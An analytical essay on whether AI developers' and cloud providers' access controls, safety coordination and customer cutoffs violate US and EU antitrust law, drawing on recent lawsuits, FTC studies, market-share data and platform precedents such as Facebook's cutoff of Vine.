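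Amodei accepted that coordination might break antitrust law. He asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). A day later Chris Lehane, who heads policy at OpenAI, said that its joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun some weeks earlier.

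On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a proposed class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which makes the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They rely on public statements and press reports, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

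The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their case has obvious gaps, because executives who publicly agree that slower progress would be good may not have promised one another anything, and the subscribers would have to show that their services became worse than they would otherwise have been. Even a weak suit can discourage cooperation, because the companies must pay to defend against it and a court may order them to hand over internal messages.

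The waiver has few supporters in Washington. Senators had sought a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law. President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration saw the request as an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

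Amodei's waiver covered conversations about safety, which are less risky than an agreement to refuse service. It would not have allowed suppliers to cut off a developer together. The companies seem to have asked for something different, since Law360 describes them as seeking a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested that companies describe a plan to the Justice Department or the FTC and ask for a written opinion before carrying it out. One respondent cited *Professional Engineers* to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition at all. Another preferred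 direct regulation of AI, and a third thought a standard-setting body could handle safety under existing law.

The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, and in 2026 they asked for comments on a replacement. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, wants to restore the old guidelines' protection for groups with up to 20 percent of a market. That would not help the three largest cloud companies, which together have about three times that share.

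Felstead considers a law the cleanest solution. If a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a defined danger threshold, those that obeyed would not be conspiring with each other. A statute could also protect suppliers by ordering them to refuse to supply a developer after an official finding. Without a statute, each supplier could copy the browser makers by writing a public standard into its own contracts and deciding alone when a customer had broken it. The supplier would risk losing that customer to a competitor.

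## Do access controls entrench incumbents?

A supplier that acts alone in refusing a customer avoids the law on boycotts, but it might still use a safety standard to protect its own products. Lambert accused Anthropic of doing this with its hidden limits on Fable 5, and the Trump administration made a similar accusation about the laboratories' request for an antitrust exemption.

Denying a firm access entrenches a company, making it harder to displace, when the company sells a rival product, the excluded firm has no good substitute, and entry becomes more expensive for others as well. Microsoft's cutoff of Unit 8200 does not meet the first condition because Microsoft was not competing with the unit. OpenAI's threat to Cursor does not meet the second because Cursor had other models to offer.

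Harm to one rival is different from harm to competition, which shows up as higher prices, worse products or less choice for customers. Losing most of its Claude capacity hurt Windsurf, but its customers could still use Claude in Cursor. Meta's ban directly reduced users' choice by removing every general-purpose assistant except its own from WhatsApp.

A cutoff can also harm competition by discouraging companies that have not yet entered. A start-up that depends on a larger rival's input will enter only if:

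profit with access − chance of a cutoff × loss from a cutoff > cost of entry

Suppose a coding start-up expects to earn $50 million, but sees a 30 percent chance that its model supplier will cut it off, which would reduce its earnings by $40 million. Its expected earnings are then $38 million, so it won't enter the market if entry costs $40 million. If it could switch to a good open-weight model and lose only $10 million, its expected earnings would be $47 million and it would enter. This deterrence is hard to measure because nobody records the companies that never started.

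### The partnerships between cloud companies and laboratories

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) is the most detailed official study of these relationships. The agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over internal documents, and its staff examined material up to September 2024. They also summarised the money that press reports and the companies had made public:

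| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75bn | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8bn | At least $4bn |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55bn | At least $3bn |

The staff call this "circular spending" because much of the investment returns to the investor as cloud revenue. One cloud company wrote that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the machines or use them itself.

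The contracts gave the cloud companies more than revenue. At least one developer could not release a model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud. One cloud company received weekly revenue figures from its partner. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, which developers' no-compete clauses forbid ordinary customers from doing.

The documents also show that small developers had trouble getting chips. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve "a growing number of startups" that needed bursts of computing power. Another complained that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. The documents do not show that a cloud company withheld chips to protect its partner, which the staff raised only as a possibility. The staff collected no evidence from excluded companies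 and said that a full competition analysis was beyond the report's scope. Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part (Ferguson 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*).

The staff also warned that partnerships could make it hard for developers to change providers. OpenAI's public code suggests that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after their 2019 deal. Since then OpenAI has negotiated an end to exclusivity, and Anthropic buys from four large providers, so the lock-in was weaker than the staff feared. But in return OpenAI had to promise to spend a lot more with Microsoft, which a smaller developer could not do.

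### Is the market becoming more concentrated?

Cloud services have become slightly less concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 61 percent of the market in late 2023 and 63 percent two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). The firm's figures for the third quarter of 2026, which appear in Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, put them back at 61 percent:

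| Third quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | Whole market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | $107bn |
| 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | $168bn |

The three companies' contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 1,410 to 1,293. SpaceX entered the ranking with 3 percent and Anthropic with 2 percent.

Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's figure includes chips that the owners use themselves, while Synergy's measures customer spending on all cloud services. Google holds about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. The other four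 rely mainly on Nvidia.

Neither measure shows why shares changed. The largest companies may have bought more chips simply because they had more money. The figures show which companies could exclude others, but finding out whether exclusion caused the concentration would require studying particular cases in which access was refused.

### What happens to outside developers

The best studies of lost access concern phones. In April 2021 Apple began to require that apps ask permission before using the iPhone's advertising identifier, a number that lets advertisers follow a person from one app to another. *The Impact of Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework on the App Ecosystem* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2023) compared apps in Apple's store with apps in Google's, which had made no such change. Developers did not leave Apple's store, but compared with Android developers they used fewer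 outside tools for selling advertisements and more for logins and payments. The study counted apps and their components, so it does not measure how much money developers lost.

Other research examines what happens when a platform's owner launches a competing product, which is often the motive for restricting access. Wen and Zhu (2019), in *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, found that Android developers reduced innovation and raised prices on apps that Google threatened to compete with, and moved their effort to other apps. By contrast, Foerderer, Kude and colleagues (2018), in *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?*, found that after Google launched its Photos app in 2015, competing photography apps became 9.6 percent more likely to release major updates than similar apps elsewhere in the store. They attributed this to the attention Google had drawn to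 photography apps. The developers in both studies could still use Android, so the results probably understate the harm from being refused access.

*Open Platform Strategies and Innovation* (Kevin Boudreau, 2010) compared 21 handheld computing systems from 1990 to 2004 and found that opening a system to independent hardware makers sped up the development of new devices by up to five times. Cases in which AI developers were cut off from data, models or computing power are too few and too recent for a similar study.

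### Do compliance rules favour large companies?

Safety conditions could entrench large companies even if a supplier applied them fairly, because many compliance costs do not depend on a company's size. A $2 million audit costs 20 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 million, and 0.005 percent for one that earns $40 billion.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied example of a broad compliance rule for technology companies:

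| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* | Start-up funding in the EU and the US, before and after | 17.6 percent fewer weekly deals in the EU, and 39.6 percent less money in the average deal, relative to the US |
| Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* | 4.1 million Android apps, 2016 to 2019 | About a third of apps left, and the number of new ones fell by half |
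| Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), *Privacy and Market Concentration* | Outside technology on more than 27,000 websites | Sites used 15 percent fewer vendors after a week, and concentration among vendors rose by 17 percent |

The funding study covers only a few months after the rule took effect, so its results may partly reflect investors waiting to see how regulators would behave. The website study is the most direct evidence of entrenchment, since it found that sites dropped small vendors and kept Google and Facebook. But most of that effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, and it lasted only among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

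The GDPR covers almost any business that handles personal data. California's AI safety law, SB 53, spares start-ups by putting its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Private access rules usually have no such threshold. For example, a small security firm that applies for Anthropic's Red Team access needs the same background checks and device controls as a large one.

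### Facebook and the apps that competed with it

Facebook is the best-documented case of a company using API access against competitors. It opened its platform to outside developers in 2007. A new social app could use the friends API to show users which of their Facebook friends had already joined, so new users did not start with an empty network. In 2011 Facebook banned apps on its site from promoting apps on competing social platforms.

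Twitter launched Vine, an app for six-second videos, on 24 January 2013. The same day, Facebook executive Justin Osofsky proposed in an email shutting off Vine's access to Facebook's friends API. Mark Zuckerberg replied, "Yup, go for it." The next day Facebook clarified that apps could not use its platform to replicate its core products. It also cut off two messaging apps, Voxer and MessageMe, that year. Facebook dropped the rule just before the British Parliament published the emails in December 2018.

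Vine could use Twitter's network in place of Facebook's friend lists, and it reached the top of Apple's App Store within three months. Twitter announced its closure in 2016. The cutoff probably did less damage than Twitter's failure to pay Vine's popular performers and competition from Instagram, which Facebook owned and which added video in June 2013. Snapchat and TikTok later grew without Facebook's friend lists. The smaller apps had less to fall back on, and the rule was a warning to every developer not to build anything too close to Facebook's products.

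Facebook also had a good privacy reason for closing part of the platform. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained data on up to 87 million people through an app that collected information about its users' friends. In 2015 Facebook ended most apps' access to such data. However, the documents that Parliament published weaken the privacy explanation, because they show that Facebook let some companies, including Airbnb, Netflix and Lyft, keep fuller access.

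The FTC and 46 states sued Facebook in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp and its limits on competing apps' access to its APIs. Judge James Boasberg dismissed the API claims in 2021. He ruled that a general policy of refusing access to rivals was lawful. He said cutting off particular apps might have been illegal, but Facebook had done that in 2013, too long ago for an injunction. An appeals court rejected the states' version of the claim in 2023.

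Only the purchases went to trial. In November 2025 Boasberg found that the FTC had not proved that Meta, formerly Facebook, had a monopoly in "personal social networking", as Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025) explains. He counted YouTube and TikTok as competitors, according to Bloomberg Law's *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case* (2026). The FTC appealed in January 2026. It argues that Boasberg should have assessed Meta's power as of the date the agency sued, not the time of the trial, according to Law360's *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* The appeal was still pending in late August, when a group that supports Meta filed the brief described in Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks D.C. Circuit to Reject FTC’s Implausible Antitrust Accusation Against Meta* (2026).

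The FTC sued seven years after the 2013 cutoffs, when an order could no longer help the excluded apps, so no court has decided whether the cutoffs harmed competition.

### American law on one company's refusal

In the United States, even a monopolist may usually choose its customers. The main exception comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell the smaller company lift tickets even at full retail price. The smaller company's market share fell from about 20 percent to 11 percent over four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the larger company because it had given up profitable sales and annoyed its own customers to hurt a rival.

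The Court limited the exception in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), in which a customer complained that Verizon had been slow to connect competing telephone companies to its network. The justices placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of antitrust liability. They warned that forced sharing may discourage investment, that judges are poor at setting prices and terms, and that negotiations between rivals can lead to collusion. Verizon had also dealt with these rivals only because a statute required it to.

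A federal appeals court applied the test to software in 2013, in Novell's case against Microsoft. In 1994 Microsoft had withdrawn support for some Windows 95 interfaces that it had shown to outside developers. Novell, which owned the word processor WordPerfect, said that this delayed its product and helped Microsoft's Word. The court ruled for Microsoft. Judge Neil Gorsuch wrote that ending cooperation is illegal only if the monopolist gives up short-term profit to weaken a rival, and that Novell had not shown Microsoft had done this.

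Antitrust law gives AI customers little protection against a supplier cutting off their access. Several companies sell leading models, so a court would probably not call any of them a monopolist. Even a monopolist could defend a cutoff by showing that its own product gained enough sales to make up for the lost customer's revenue. That defence is strongest when the supplier competes directly with the customer, which is also when exclusion is most likely to entrench the supplier.

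### European law on one company's refusal

The traditional European test is almost as strict. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the home-delivery network of Mediaprint, whose newspapers had about 47 percent of daily circulation. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing access is abusive only if the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the company requesting it, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. A network is not indispensable just because one small newspaper cannot afford to build its own.

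The Court of Justice of the European Union relaxed the test in February 2025. Google had refused to let JuicePass, an app for finding electric-car chargers, run on Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. Google cited security and the lack of a suitable template, and Italy's competition authority fined it €102 million, as teiss reported. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that such a refusal can be abusive even if the app could survive without access, as long as the owner built the platform for outside companies to use.

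A dominant company may even have to create the template that an excluded app needs, for an appropriate fee, as Clifford Chance's *EU's Highest Court in Android Auto* (2025) explains. The company can still be liable if the excluded app and its competitors kept growing. The European Commission relied on similar reasoning when it ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp. Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU* (2025) nevertheless calls the Android Auto judgment "not a straight win" for the Italian authority.

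The new rule fits AI model APIs well, since developers built them for outside companies to use. But it applies only to dominant companies, so an excluded customer would still have to show that the developer excluding it is dominant.

### When a safety reason counts

In the Android Auto case the Court accepted that a company may refuse access to its platform if providing a template would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or would be technically impossible. The company has to prove this, so a vague claim about security is not enough. If the only problem is that no template exists yet, the company must develop one within a reasonable time.

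American courts also accept security as a business reason. In 2023 a federal appeals court accepted Apple's argument that its control over iPhone apps protected users' security and privacy, and rejected most of the claims that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought against it. Stricter rules apply to agreements among competitors, such as the one made by the engineers who lost at the Supreme Court in 1978.

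Competition authorities can penalize an access rule that has a legitimate purpose if it is applied unevenly. In March 2025 France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over its rules for apps' access to the advertising identifier. The authority accepted the goal of protecting privacy but found that Apple's way of pursuing it was neither necessary nor proportionate. Other companies' apps had to ask users for consent twice, while Apple treated its own advertising more leniently.

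These cases suggest judging an access control by whether its holder obeys the same rule, whether there is evidence of the danger, and whether a narrower measure would work. Fable 5's visible limits on help with hacking do fairly well by these criteria, since Anthropic tested the danger and offers exemptions to verified defenders. Its limit on AI development does worse, because Anthropic uses Claude in its own research and offered no exemption to careful rivals. The clauses that forbid building any competing product do worst, because they apply to harmless products too.

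### Leaving a provider and losing one

The EU's Data Act, whose cloud rules took effect in September 2025, makes it easier to leave a provider. A customer can begin to switch with no more than two months' notice, and the provider must normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 2027, providers cannot charge for switching. As Constantin noted about Cursor, the rules don't protect a customer that its provider drops. That customer gets only the notice its contract promises.

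In June 2026 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should fall under the Digital Markets Act, although they did not meet its numerical thresholds. Its *Commission reaches preliminary position* (2026) calls them an important gateway between businesses and their customers. On 8 December the Commission brought both services under the act and gave the companies six months to comply, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU tightens competition rules for Amazon, Microsoft cloud services*. Amazon said it would appeal. The decision still does not require the companies to offer fair terms of access to their clouds, because that duty covers app stores, search engines and social networks.

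Requiring providers to give a minimum notice period before ending a contract would help most. It would make it easier for customers to switch without forcing anyone to supply a rival indefinitely. The rule would need an exception for immediate danger, such as a customer running cyberattacks.

### Other suppliers, open models and the right to refuse

Defenders of the right to refuse say that customers have plenty of choice, an argument that holds better for computing power than for the strongest models. Synergy's analyst John Dinsdale told Haranas that the top 20 cloud providers now include CoreWeave, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, though he expects many newcomers to struggle to make a profit. Epoch AI notes that much of the world's AI computing power does not go to the leading laboratories, so a smaller developer can look for it elsewhere. But for some time, no other company had a model as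 good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The leading laboratories also sell their own coding tools, so each has a motive to refuse a coding start-up, and they could all do so without any agreement.

Open-weight models protect a customer from being shut down, but protect it less well from falling behind its competitors. A start-up that has to use a model several months older than its competitor's can stay in business but may lose customers who want the best model.

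The argument that access controls protect investment is strongest when the controls target distillation. Amodei said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and a developer would have less reason to spend that much if rivals could copy the result cheaply. The argument is weaker for restricting ordinary sales, since a customer such as Cursor pays for what it uses.

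The best historical test of forced sharing comes from AT&T's Bell System, the American telephone monopoly. In 1956 the government made Bell license its existing patents free of charge. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, found that other companies then innovated more, but only outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, where Bell could still keep competitors out of the equipment market, the free patents had no measurable effect. The decree covered only existing patents, so the case is weak evidence on whether companies would invest less if they expected to share future inventions. The findings do suggest that access to a technology helps competitors only if they can also reach customers.

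Companies also need to refuse some users to protect others, as Facebook's experience with Cambridge Analytica shows. This justifies excluding people who misuse a service or closing an interface that exposes private data, but not excluding a company because it competes. Osofsky mentioned no danger to users when he proposed to cut off Vine, so competition was probably the motive.
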